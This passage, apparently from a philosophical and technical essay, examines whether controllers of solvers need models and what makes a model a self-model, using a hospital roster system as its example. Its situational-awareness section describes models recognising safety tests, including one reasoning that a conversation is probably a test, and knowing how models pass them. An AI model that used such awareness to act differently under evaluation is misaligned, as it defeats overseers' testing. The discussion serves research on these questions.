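Time that the system spends on control is also time it cannot spend on the roster. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide the total into three parts:

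total time = solving + metareasoning + partition analysis

The partition analysis is the calculation that decides how to divide time between the other two.

In their simplest case, the controller decides only when to stop. The solver's quality after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off, and each second costs c. The best moment to stop is when a little more searching would gain exactly as much as it costs, which gives

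best running time = ln(k / c) / k

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, this is 9.16 seconds. Doubling c reduces it to 2.23 seconds. The solver model here consists only of the number k.

Metareasoning can also make the solver faster, for example by finding a better formulation of the problem. Suppose the roster search has k = 0.1, so that it takes 23 seconds to reach 90% of full quality, and each second of preparation raises k by 0.05. By Horvitz and Breese's method, the best division is about 4.8 seconds of preparation and 6.8 seconds of search, which together take about half the original time. With 20 seconds of preparation, the search takes only 2.1 seconds, but the total is 22.1 seconds, nearly as long as with no preparation. If each second of preparation raised k by less than about 0.004, skipping preparation would be fastest.

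To find this balance, the partition analysis needs the figure 0.05, which measures the benefit of each second of preparation. That figure describes the controller's work, so the analysis contains a small model of the controller and is a third level above it.

### The regress of controllers

The third level takes time too, so something has to decide how much to give it. Lin and colleagues ran into the same regress. They proved that, for a broad class of planning problems, optimal metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than solving the problem itself, but in practice it still takes appreciably more computation. The agent then has to ration its metareasoning, which is a further decision problem, and so on through levels that each take more computation than the last.

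Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, argues that with a good solver, perfect metareasoning will probably do worse than none, because the system uses more computation to reach the same solution. A moderate amount of metareasoning can still do better than either. Sezener compares this to training a neural network, where many quick, slightly inaccurate adjustments often achieve more than a few carefully calculated ones.

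In daily life, people stop deliberating about how to decide at some finite point, and *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (Hanti Lin, 2014) takes the problem to be explaining what makes this rational. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) reviews two strategies, one that weakens the norms of rationality and another that judges behaviour by the rationality of the deliberation that led to it.

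The economist Barton Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991) addresses the charge that the regress makes the theory inconsistent. According to this charge, if people choose actions imperfectly because choosing well takes effort, there is no reason to assume that they choose their decision methods perfectly. Lipman imagines a choice between $100 and a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The chooser knows how the prize is defined but not what it is worth. Computing its value is a third option, and the difficulty of doing so may also be uncertain. A fourth option is to buy a book of algorithms, which might help.

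Lipman adds all such options to the model, then the chooser's uncertainty about them, then every way of reducing that uncertainty. He proves that this process reaches a fixed point, after which another round adds nothing. An ordinary infinite series of rounds is not always enough, so the proof uses transfinite sequences, which continue beyond it. At the fixed point, the chooser takes whichever option looks best, perhaps based on mistaken beliefs. Only the theorist goes through the sequence, so the result supports the theory's consistency but doesn't give engineers a procedure that a controller could run.

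Engineers stop the regress by making the top level use so little computation that controlling it would gain nothing. Horvitz and Breese solve their equations in advance, so the running system only has to put numbers into a formula, which takes the same short time for every problem (0.01 seconds in their example). Sung and colleagues also calculate the stopping policy from their table beforehand.

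Lin and colleagues instead use a myopic rule. It bases its forecasts on upper and lower bounds that the planner keeps on the cost of reaching the goal, so it needs no data from earlier problems. The rule performed well in their experiments despite its short horizon.

None of these methods requires the controller to have a model of itself. The ward's controller has a profile of the solver, a penalty for each second of delay and a rule for stopping. It has no record of how it applies the rule or how often it stops too early. Horvitz and Breese's equations include the time that the partition analysis takes, but as a constant, which does not affect the best running time for the solver. If the hospital added a second controller to correct the first, the second would need a profile of the first but not of itself. So if the composite system has a self-model, as the relocation argument holds, that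 model may cover the solver but not the top controller.

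## Whether good control requires a model at all

The relocation argument assumes that controlling a capable solver well requires a model of that solver. Most of the controllers described so far have such a model, but this may only reflect how engineers like to build them. Nelson and Narens treated the model as necessary, relying on a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

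### What Conant and Ashby proved

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that controlling a complex system, such as the traffic around an airport, requires modeling it. They consider a system with various states, a regulator (their word for a controller) that responds to each state, and an outcome that depends on both. The regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

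Suppose that whenever the roster search stalls, the controller tosses a coin to decide whether to stop or restart it, and the two responses lead to different outcomes. The controller could make the outcomes more predictable by favouring the response whose outcome is already more common, so it is not optimal. An optimal controller can therefore choose at random only between responses with the same outcome. This randomness achieves nothing, so Conant and Ashby remove it by keeping one response for each state of the system. They call the resulting rule a model because the controller's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". They also acknowledge that a controller with pointless randomness can do equally well without being a model.

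Their proof supports a much weaker claim than their title. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the rule could assign the same response to every state. The roster controller could stop every search after three seconds, however the search was going, and still count as a model of the solver. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it never has to infer that state from evidence. Low entropy also requires only consistent outcomes, so a controller that always delivered the same bad roster would be optimal.

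Wentworth repaired the theorem in two steps. He first showed that every optimal regulator without needless complexity behaves as though it calculated the probability of each state from its evidence, then chose its action from those probabilities alone. It need not actually do the calculation. He then found conditions under which the regulator must hold the probabilities internally. Information arrives at two times, and the regulator can carry only a summary from the first to the second. The later information determines which decision it faces. To save storage, the summary must be as small as optimal decisions allow. The possible decisions are also varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities would require different actions in at least one of them. Wentworth proved that, under these conditions, the smallest adequate summary is equivalent to the probabilities themselves.

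A controller has to keep a model when the decisions it may face later vary. Suppose the roster controller monitors the search for three seconds and only then receives the penalty for each further second of delay. If the penalty is always 0.06, the controller needs to store only whether the next second is likely to gain more than 0.06. If the penalty could take any value, it has to store the expected gain itself.

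### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple machines that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that also covers these machines. They start with a set of acceptable combinations of a regulator's state and its environment's state. The regulator is good if some of these combinations form a group that the regulator and environment never leave once they are in it.

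An observer can use this group to attribute beliefs to the regulator. The regulator's "belief" in a given state is the set of environment states that the group pairs with that state. Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs always change consistently with the evidence, so that after each step the set includes every environment state that a careful reasoner would still consider possible. The beliefs also always imply that the regulator is meeting its goal.

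An observer can attribute true beliefs about a roster's score to a timer that contains only a counter. Suppose the ward accepts any roster that scores at least 0.8. From any roster scoring at least 0.5, the solver always reaches 0.7 within one second and 0.8 within two. The timer starts at 1 when the score is at least 0.5, adds 1 each second, and stops the search at 3. At a count of 1, the observer can attribute to it the belief that the score is at least 0.5. At 2, the belief becomes "at least 0.7", and at 3 it becomes "at least 0.8". These beliefs are true and change at the right moments.

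Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state, so the beliefs that an observer attributes to it never change. They call such a model trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose attributed beliefs would reflect what the detective has learned. The timer is close to the doorstop because nothing the solver does can change the timer's count. A controller that reads the solver's scores and consults a conditional performance profile is closer to the detective.

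The observer also has to choose where the regulator ends and its environment begins, and what the regulator's goal is. Virgo and colleagues note that their definition is otherwise nearly symmetrical between the two sides. An observer could therefore treat the solver as the regulator and attribute beliefs about the controller to it. In this sense, even a self-ignorant solver could have a model of its controller. If the relocation argument used "model" this way, its first premise would be true of every controller that works, but we could infer nothing about danger from it.

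A stricter approach measures how much information a regulator contains about the system. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) says that a regulator contains a model if knowing the regulator's program shortens the shortest possible description of the system's program, so the regulator need not contain a replica of the system. The regulator's success is the number of bits by which the shortest description of the system's output is shorter than it would be without regulation. Ruffini proved an upper limit on the probability of any particular pairing of system and regulator, given the output. That limit halves for every bit by which their shared information falls short of the regulator's success. Very successful regulation is therefore evidence of shared structure. However, the measure disregards small amounts of information, so a single well-chosen stopping time would hardly register.

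### Recovering a model from an agent's behaviour

Richens and colleagues looked for evidence of a model in what an agent does. They asked whether an outsider could work out how an environment behaves just by giving a capable agent different goals and watching its choices. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
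- The agent has at least two possible actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another doesn't change over time.
- The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.
- The agent receives a goal, which is an ordered list of subgoals or a choice between several such lists. The depth of the goal, n, is the length of its longest list.
- The agent's choices are not random. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

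The theorem requires nothing about how engineers built or trained the agent.

Suppose an outsider wants to know how often a stalled roster search recovers after a restart. The outsider offers the controller a choice between two goals: at most r recoveries in the next ten restarts, or more than r. The controller can't change the odds, so it does best by choosing the more likely goal, and its first action shows which one it chose. If the true probability of recovery is 0.3, the chance of more than two recoveries is 0.62, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. As the outsider raises r, an optimal controller therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 3. The outsider can infer from this switch that the probability of recovery is roughly between 0.26 and 0.36, and could narrow the range by offering goals that cover more restarts.

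An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues proved that, if p is the true probability, the error in the recovered figure is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a goal depth of 101, the maximum error is √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.075. A depth of 101 corresponds to fifty trials, with two subgoals for each trial and one for the opening choice. At a depth of 401, the maximum error is half as large. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on goals of depth 901 still reveals the probability to within 0.075. But for a rare event with a probability of 0.01, the maximum error at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015. This is more than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

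Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the assumption about failure rates. Even so, the average error in the recovered model was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. Richens and colleagues claim only that an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains the information needed to recover the model, not that the agent uses that information to plan.

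The theorem depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also considered myopic agents, which are optimal only for goals they must reach immediately after their first action. Such an agent can choose the action most likely to succeed without knowing how likely success is. They proved that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the environment's probabilities from an optimal myopic agent's policy. Myopic agents therefore don't need a model of those probabilities.

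Myopic agents may still have a model. The myopic policy in metareasoning, for example, needs one to predict the outcome of the next computation. The result about myopic agents means only that success at one-step goals doesn't prove that an agent has a model.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that can choose at random. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two incompatible goals always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but nothing can be learned from its choices. The guaranteed accuracy is also lower. With the same probability of 0.5, failure rate of 0.1 and goal depth of 101, Cifuentes's formula gives a maximum error of about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

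Cifuentes also proved that this version holds when the agent can't fully observe its environment, even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states. For the goals in the proof, acting at random after the first step is as good as any other strategy. The agent needs its knowledge of the probabilities only to make the first choice, and it may achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has.

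The result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. Cifuentes warns that it might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking longer, since acting at random is slow. He also showed that goals offering a choice between just two lists of subgoals are enough to recover a model from a non-random agent. That agent can therefore be much less general than the original theorem assumed.

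### The solver as the controller's environment

Both Richens and colleagues and Cifuentes wrote about agents in an environment and did not discuss metareasoning. Applying their theorems to a controller, with the solver as its environment, is an inference from their work, and the fit is imperfect.

The roster search has a finite number of states if the controller divides time and quality into steps. Its transition probabilities stay the same as long as nobody changes the solver, the server or the kind of roster. But the best roster's score never falls, so a search that has reached 0.80 can't return to 0.50, and the controller can get from any state to any other only if it can restart the search. The controller also observes only the score and the time, which leaves out much of the solver's state. Cifuentes's extension doesn't require the controller to observe the full state, but it doesn't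 allow for a penalty on time, which is the reason the roster controller has a stopping rule.

For stopping rules, a simpler argument includes the time penalty. In the five-second roster profile, the second second of search gains 0.20 on average, the third 0.10, the fourth 0.05 and the fifth 0.02. The best stopping time, in whole seconds, therefore depends on the penalty as follows:

| Penalty per second | Best stopping time |
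|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 1 second |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 2 seconds |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 seconds |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 4 seconds |
| Below 0.02 | 5 seconds or more |

An outsider without the profile could vary the controller's penalty and note where its stopping time changes. It changes at 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, which are exactly the expected gains. A controller that stops at the best time for every penalty therefore contains these gains, even if nobody stored them in it. If the controller works only with a penalty of 0.06, the outsider can infer only that the third second gains at least 0.06 and the fourth at most 0.06.

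A controller that serves twenty wards, with restarts, changing penalties and long sequences of tasks, fits the theorem's assumptions much better than a fixed stopping rule for one ward does. The first premise of the relocation argument is therefore plausible for general-purpose controllers but doubtful for a controller that does one job under constant conditions.

### Stopping rules learned from outcomes

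As Richens and colleagues recount, Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations. A controller could follow this advice by watching the solver instead of predicting it. For instance, it could stop the search after ten seconds without an improvement.

Such a rule reacts only after those ten seconds have passed. Conant and Ashby make a similar point about a cow's blood temperature. One centre in the cow's brain generates heat only after the blood has cooled, so it can't keep the temperature perfectly steady on its own. Normally, nerves in the skin detect cold air first, and the cow starts to warm itself before its blood cools.

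A controller can also learn when to stop without learning to predict the solver. Sung and colleagues compared this approach, which they call model-free, with their table of frequencies for robot path planners. It is easy to calculate when the controller should have stopped once a recorded run is complete, so they labelled every earlier moment "continue" and every later one "stop", then trained two neural networks to reproduce the labels. One, a classifier, received five measurements of the run's progress. The other, a recurrent network that reads a sequence step by step, received the whole history.

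The table below gives their results for one of three planners. The score is the weighted quality of the path minus the weighted time taken, so time matters more when the weight on quality is lower. "Perfect hindsight" is the score from stopping every run at its best moment. "Fixed time" is the score from stopping every run at the average of the best stopping times in the training data.

| Weight on quality | Perfect hindsight | Model-based | Classifier | Recurrent network | Fixed time |
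|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.677 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.670 | 0.575 |
| 0.6 | 0.442 | 0.414 | 0.399 | 0.401 | 0.341 |
| 0.4 | 0.244 | 0.168 | 0.195 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| 0.2 | 0.096 | 0.031 | 0.079 | 0.074 | 0.072 |

A model-free rule came closest to perfect hindsight in eight of the twelve combinations of planner and weight, and the model-based rule came closest in the other four, though several of the differences were small. When the penalty for time was highest, even the fixed time did at least as well as the model-based rule with all three planners.

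The classifier used two measurements that the model-based rule lacked, because estimating a table that included them took more than a day. The comparison therefore shows that a stopping rule can be easier to learn than a model of the solver, but not that a model with the same measurements would have done worse.

The model-free rules need new labels and new training whenever the weight on quality changes, because Sung and colleagues calculated the labels for one particular weight. This limitation fits the theorems. Sung and colleagues' table of frequencies does not include the weight, so the same table yields a stopping rule for any weight. The model-free rules perform well at the one trade-off they were trained for, where a controller does not need a full model. MetaCtrl's controller likewise learned from rewards, without being trained to predict its solver.

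### When the designer does the modelling

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) applies the standard of optimality to the whole program rather than to each decision, because metareasoning itself takes computation time. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the machine can run has higher expected utility in the environments where it will be used, after accounting for every delay. The designer looks for this program beforehand, so the running system doesn't have to evaluate its own computations.

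In their simplest cases, the designer has several decision procedures, each with a known running time and expected quality. With a fixed deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time instead reduces the result's value by a fixed amount, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss.

For the roster, the designer can treat searches of one to five whole seconds as five separate procedures, and choose the three-second search if the penalty is 0.06 per second. The finished program runs the solver for three seconds and delivers the result. It contains no profile, no penalty and no calculation of the value of further search.

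Russell and Subramanian also consider deadlines that arrive at random. Their example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. In their simulation, the designer can choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. An algorithm chooses a sequence of networks based on their accuracies, their running times and the pattern of arrivals. The machine runs the sequence until the next letter arrives, then uses the answer from the best network that has finished. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence did about 7% better.

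Extra computing power can sometimes replace knowledge of the deadline. Russell and Subramanian describe a universal program that runs the best program for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two, four, eight and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well at every moment as a program designed for the actual deadline. If a signal announces the deadline, the universal program needs no further information. But if delay lowers the value of the result and no signal comes, the designer must supply a target quality at which to stop, and setting it correctly requires knowing what quality the best program would reach.

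### Whether the model has vanished

The engineers used a performance profile, which is a model of the solver, to choose the three-second search, but the controller contains only the number three. Many other profiles would have led to the same number, so nobody could reconstruct the original from it. The engineers could delete the profile from their files, and the roster program would run exactly as before.

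The relocation argument works only if the model is inside the composite system. In its second premise, that system consists of the solver and the controller, which excludes the designers. If we counted the designers as part of the system because it depends on their knowledge, an ordinary thermostat would have a self-model because its designers understood thermostats. It is more reasonable to say that the first premise is false of some good controllers. For those controllers, the separation leaves the composite system without the kind of self-model the relocation argument describes.

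The learned stopping rules are harder to classify because they contain part of a solver model that nobody wrote down. Sung and colleagues trained their networks on 4,500 recorded runs. The networks no longer need those recordings, but their weights still contain some of the information in them. An outsider could feed a network invented histories and see which ones it would continue. This would show where the network predicts that further search is worthwhile at one trade-off, but not how much improvement it predicts.

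Keeping the model out of the controller makes the system less adaptable. If the hospital buys a server that runs the search twice as fast, the best stopping time falls from three seconds to about two, but the controller will keep using three until somebody measures the search again. In Russell and Subramanian's paper, the algorithm that learns the quality of each procedure is outside the agent, so an outside process would make the correction. If the hospital instead had the controller measure the solver regularly and reset its own stopping time, the controller would need a record of how quality improves with running time, and the composite system would again contain a model of the solver.

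## What makes a model a self-model

The ward's controller holds a performance profile of its solver, and under premise 3 of the relocation argument, that profile is a self-model. But computer scientists and philosophers have set very different standards for self-models, and the profile meets only some of them.

### Models as answers to questions

According to Marvin Minsky's *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), one object is a model of another, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use the first to answer questions about the second. The observer is essential to this definition, because a bus map is a good model of a city for a passenger but a bad one for a plumber looking for water mains.

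The definition also helps explain why the doorstop to which Virgo and colleagues' theorem attributes beliefs has no self-model. A person might use the doorstop to answer a question about the door, which makes it a model for that person, but the doorstop doesn't answer questions itself. A model is a self-model only if the system that uses it is also the system it describes. The ward's controller uses its profile to estimate how much another second of search will gain. The program that always stops after three seconds can't make that estimate, so it has no model of the solver in Minsky's sense.

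Minsky saw no logical obstacle to a complete self-model. A machine can hold a full description of itself and use that description to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation. It can study a record of an earlier state, but it can't analyse each step while taking it, because it would never get past the first. A self-model can be much simpler than the machine, and the model inside it can be empty, so it doesn't have to contain an endless series of smaller models.

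To be a self-model, a model must at least be about the system that holds and uses it, a condition we can call aboutness.

### Causal connection

Aboutness is an easy condition to satisfy. If the roster program could consult its own printed manual, the manual would be about the program. But the manual would go out of date as soon as engineers changed the program, and editing the manual would not change the program.

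In the 1980s, researchers on computational reflection set a higher standard. Brian Cantwell Smith had designed 3-LISP, a programming language in which a program could inspect and alter its own execution. *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (Pattie Maes, 1987) then gave a general definition of a reflective system as one that contains structures representing aspects of itself, causally connected to those aspects so that a change in either produces a corresponding change in the other. Maes gives the example of a program that steers a robot arm. If somebody pushes the arm, the program's record of the arm's position changes, and if the program changes the record, the arm moves to match.

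Reflection is common by this definition. Maes counts keeping performance statistics and deciding which computation to run next as examples. She also divides a reflective system into an object part, which works on an outside problem, and a reflective part, which works on the object part's computation. This is the division between solver and controller, except that she treats them as parts of one system from the start.

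The roster controller has this two-way connection for only some of its information. Suppose it keeps an entry that reads "running" or "stopped". If the search crashes, the entry changes to "stopped", and if the controller changes the entry to "stopped", the search ends. The profile lacks this connection. If the server changes, the profile's figures stay the same until engineers rebuild them. Raising the three-second figure from 0.80 to 0.90 would not improve the rosters. It could only change when the controller stops the search.

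A strict version of the condition would also exclude much of what people know about themselves. The overconfident learners whom Nelson and Narens describe used their confidence to decide when to stop studying, but that confidence did not improve their memory. A more reasonable condition is that changes in the system eventually change the model and that the model affects what the system does. The profile meets this weaker condition as long as a person or program keeps it up to date.

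Maes points out in a later review, *Computational reflection*, that a self-representation is never complete. Some kernel of the system has to remain outside the representation, or the system could not keep running while it modified itself. For example, the roster controller applies its stopping rule but has no model of it.

The review also mentions that by 1986 Smith used "introspection" for what Maes called reflection. He reserved "reflection" for systems that also represent themselves in relation to the world around them, for example by representing whether their data about that world are true. Nobody had built such a system at the time. A model can therefore be causally connected to the program it describes and still contain nothing about the hospital where the program runs.

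### Knowing that it is oneself

A system can also have accurate information about itself without knowing that the information is about itself. John Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. After several laps, he realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped to fix the sack in his cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he changed his behaviour only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

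Perry argues that no description can replace "I" in this explanation. His belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. Describing him as the only bearded philosopher in the shop raises the same problem, and he might have forgotten that he had shaved. Beliefs about place and time work the same way. Two lost campers can agree with every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

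In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, David Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know every fact about their world, what they lack can't be another such fact. Lewis concludes that belief consists in ascribing properties to oneself. To believe that a glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. Each god lacks a belief that ascribes to himself a property the other god doesn't have, such as living on the tallest mountain.

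Ruth Millikan (2021), in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, a revised version of a 1990 paper, rejects the idea, which these examples may suggest, that a system needs an inner word for "I". She argues that her thought of herself is special because it connects with her abilities to act in a way that her thoughts of other people do not. A prisoner who learns that the switch for the cell door is under her left index finger only has to know how to press down with that finger. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, replies that he never claimed that thought needs an inner "I", only that the word is essential to explaining the action to someone else. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, likewise define self-representation partly by its effect on motivation.

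For software, this means that printing the word "I" is weak evidence of self-knowledge. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) holds that a first-person report is about the system producing it only if "I" picks out that system. In a language model trained only to continue text, "I" probably doesn't pick out the model, since the model can continue a sailor's diary in the first person. Better evidence would be that a system changes how it controls itself by using information from a description of a system. Such a system satisfies the condition of first-person representation.

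A system can control itself successfully without such a representation. Perry gives the example of seeing a full mug of beer on the table. By seeing it, he learns that there is beer in front of him, and when he reaches for it, he brings the beer to his own lips. He doesn't also need to think about who he is. The roster controller is in a similar position because it gets readings only from its own solver and sends orders only there. It would need to work out whom information was about only if the information came by another route, such as a notice that the hospital will switch off "the roster program" at noon.

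### Four grades

Minsky's definition suggests comparing self-models by the questions they can answer. Four grades are useful here:

| Grade | What it contains in the roster system | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Performance model | Expected roster quality after each second of search | How much will another second gain? |
| Process model | How the search moves between rosters and where it tends to go wrong | Would rotating shifts among three nurses free a stalled search? |
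| Third-person description | An entry for "the roster program", with its server, its makers and its deadline | Who can switch off the roster program? |
| First-person knowledge | The same entry, linked to the system's control of itself | What will happen to me at noon, and can I affect it? |

All four grades can satisfy aboutness. Causal connection varies within each grade, since a profile may be up to date or years old. Only first-person knowledge requires first-person representation.

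The grades run from less to more knowledge of the system's place in the world, but a system need not acquire them in that order. In discussing his oracle proposal, Byrnes distinguished self-awareness, which is knowing that one exists in the world and can affect it, from introspection, which is understanding one's own thinking, such as noticing that one has an associative memory. He thought animals and robots trained by reinforcement learning were trivially self-aware in this sense. An animal may therefore have a little first-person knowledge without any process model, while a roster controller may model its own process in detail and know nothing about the hospital.

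Byrnes expected self-awareness to lead to introspection in any AI that can understand the world deeply, because the AI would notice similarities between its own thoughts and other people's. Smith's terms suggest the opposite order, in which a system first represents its own workings and later its place in the world. Both routes seem possible, and which one a system takes probably depends on whether its designers start with an agent that acts in the world or a program that monitors another program.

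### Situational awareness

First-person knowledge becomes a safety concern when it includes facts about how people test, deploy and modify the system. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adopts Ajeya Cotra's term for this, situational awareness, and defines it as the skill of identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to the system and its circumstances, and applying that knowledge when choosing actions. Researchers can test for this skill through the system's behaviour, without settling whether the system is conscious.

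Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, give a more exact definition. A model is situationally aware if

- it knows in technical detail how people develop models like it, including training, testing and deployment;
- it can recognise which of these stages it is in;
- its knowledge of both is self-locating, meaning that it knows the facts apply to itself.

Their example of the last requirement is Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. If the story mentions that the actor needs a daily medicine, he won't look for it until he suspects he is the man in the story. Similarly, a model could know how "models of this type" pass safety tests and not use the knowledge to pass one.

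Berglund and colleagues also tested an ability that such a model would need. They trained language models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, and then asked the models to respond as Pangolin, using prompts that didn't mention German. Models trained on repeated copies of the same description failed. Models trained on many paraphrases could act on the descriptions, and larger models did so more reliably. The experiment shows how a description can turn into behaviour, but because the prompt assigned the role, it doesn't show how a model discovers that a description is about itself.

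Later definitions keep the link to action. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) requires a model to know about itself, draw inferences about its situation, and act on both. The criteria in *AI Awareness* (2025) are that a model can distinguish training, testing and deployment, notice threats and other important features of its surroundings, and adapt its decisions to them.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) instead divides situational awareness into five levels: recognising that one is an AI, recognising the context, understanding one's training, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's future, and modelling oneself. The top level includes predicting one's own behaviour and knowing the limits of one's reasoning. This ordering is hard to apply to metareasoning, because a composite system with a good profile predicts its own solver's behaviour (the top level)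 without recognising that it is an AI (the bottom level). The levels may describe how a language model develops, but a system that predicts itself well does not necessarily have the abilities at the lower levels.

Sahoo and colleagues argue that better reasoning increases situational awareness because rules of inference work equally well on any subject. In one of their examples, a model reasons that safety tests involve increasingly sensitive questions and that this conversation follows the same pattern, so the conversation is probably a test. Their theorem assumes that the model already has some premises about itself. Without such premises, the same rules would produce only third-person conclusions.

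### Hard cases

Suppose a maintenance program on the hospital's server is searching for whatever is filling the disk. The cause is the program's own log, which records every step, so the disk fills faster the harder the program searches. Eventually it traces the problem to process 4127, which is the maintenance program itself, and shuts that process down. As in Perry's sugar trail, the searcher is the source of the problem, but here it never recognizes this. The program's information is about itself and causally connected in both directions, since the log grows as the program works and the program can stop any process on its list. It lacks only first-person representation. Its self-model is a process model at most, together with a thin third-person description.

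One line of code could prevent the accident by looking up the program's own process number and exempting it. Some language models have a comparable mark for their own messages. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical text in a conversation as the model's own message, as the user's, or as part of the operator's instructions. In 13 of 25 models, internal activity distinguished the model's own message from the others. Seven of these models could also report which messages were theirs, but the other six could not. No model without the mark identified its own messages.

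Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six models, testing one both with and without written reasoning. Removing the mark from a model's own message eliminated recognition, and adding it to a user's message made the model more likely to claim that message. The mark records a message's position in the conversation rather than who wrote it, since someone else may have written the text in the model's position. If someone pasted an agent's old log into a user's message, the agent would presumably treat it as the user's text. Recognition was unrelated to scores on a graduate-level science test, so a capable model may fail to recognise its own log.

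Byrnes's oracle in Mexico has more information about the world but a weaker connection to itself. When newspapers report on the oracle, its world-model gains an entry about the oracle. New behaviour changes this entry slowly, and only if journalists report it. A change in the entry may affect the oracle's answers, but it does not make the oracle match its description. The entry describes the oracle in the third person because the oracle is designed to have no first-person representation.

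Lewis discusses a close human parallel from Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library. He can't learn who or where he is from reading alone, however much he reads. This supports Byrnes's claim that third-person facts alone never produce a first-person perspective. But Lingens can also see his surroundings, and he already ascribes that view to himself. If he concludes from the books that exactly one person has such a view, and that this person is Lingens on the sixth floor, he can work out who and where he is. One first-person belief, combined with enough third-person facts, may therefore be enough for self-knowledge. To remain ignorant of itself, the oracle would have to lack even a belief such as "this is the text I am reading now".

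Suppose the ward's controller is moved to another firm's solver but keeps its old profile. Wen and colleagues made a similar move when they applied MetaCtrl to Qwen3-14B. The figures in the profile haven't changed, but the controller now uses them to answer questions about the new solver. By Minsky's definition, they are now a model of that solver, though a good model only if the two solvers happen to improve at similar rates. The live readings are causally connected to the new solver immediately, but the profile becomes connected only when somebody measures the new solver's searches. Whether the profile is about the system that holds it depends on whether the controller and the new solver form one system, which nobody could determine from the figures. First-person knowledge is different, because if the controller had known "I run on the hospital's server", the move could have made that belief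 false.

The anvil problem shows what can go wrong when an agent does not recognise a physical object as itself. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable process that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It treats each process as something it exchanges actions and observations with, and does not represent its own computation as part of any of them.

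Suppose an approximation of AIXI controls a robot arm, and the agent's processor is in a grey box beneath a shelf with an anvil on it. The agent may learn that anvils flatten boxes, but it would still expect observations and rewards to continue after the anvil fell on this box, because nothing in its model links the box to its own ability to observe and act. It might therefore drop the anvil if it expected even a small reward for doing so. A knock that disturbed the camera and reduced the reward could teach the agent to avoid knocks, but the agent could not learn from its own destruction because it would receive no observations afterwards.

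An agent with no entry for the box has no self-model. If it has an entry, that entry is a third-person description that satisfies aboutness. The entry may also be causally connected to the box, since the camera updates the entry and the arm can move the box. The agent is then in the same position as the actor who does not take his medicine. Self-ignorance is therefore a safety risk for an agent that can damage its own hardware, unless engineers protect the hardware another way. The roster solver does not have this problem because it can't reach its server.

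### The grade that control requires

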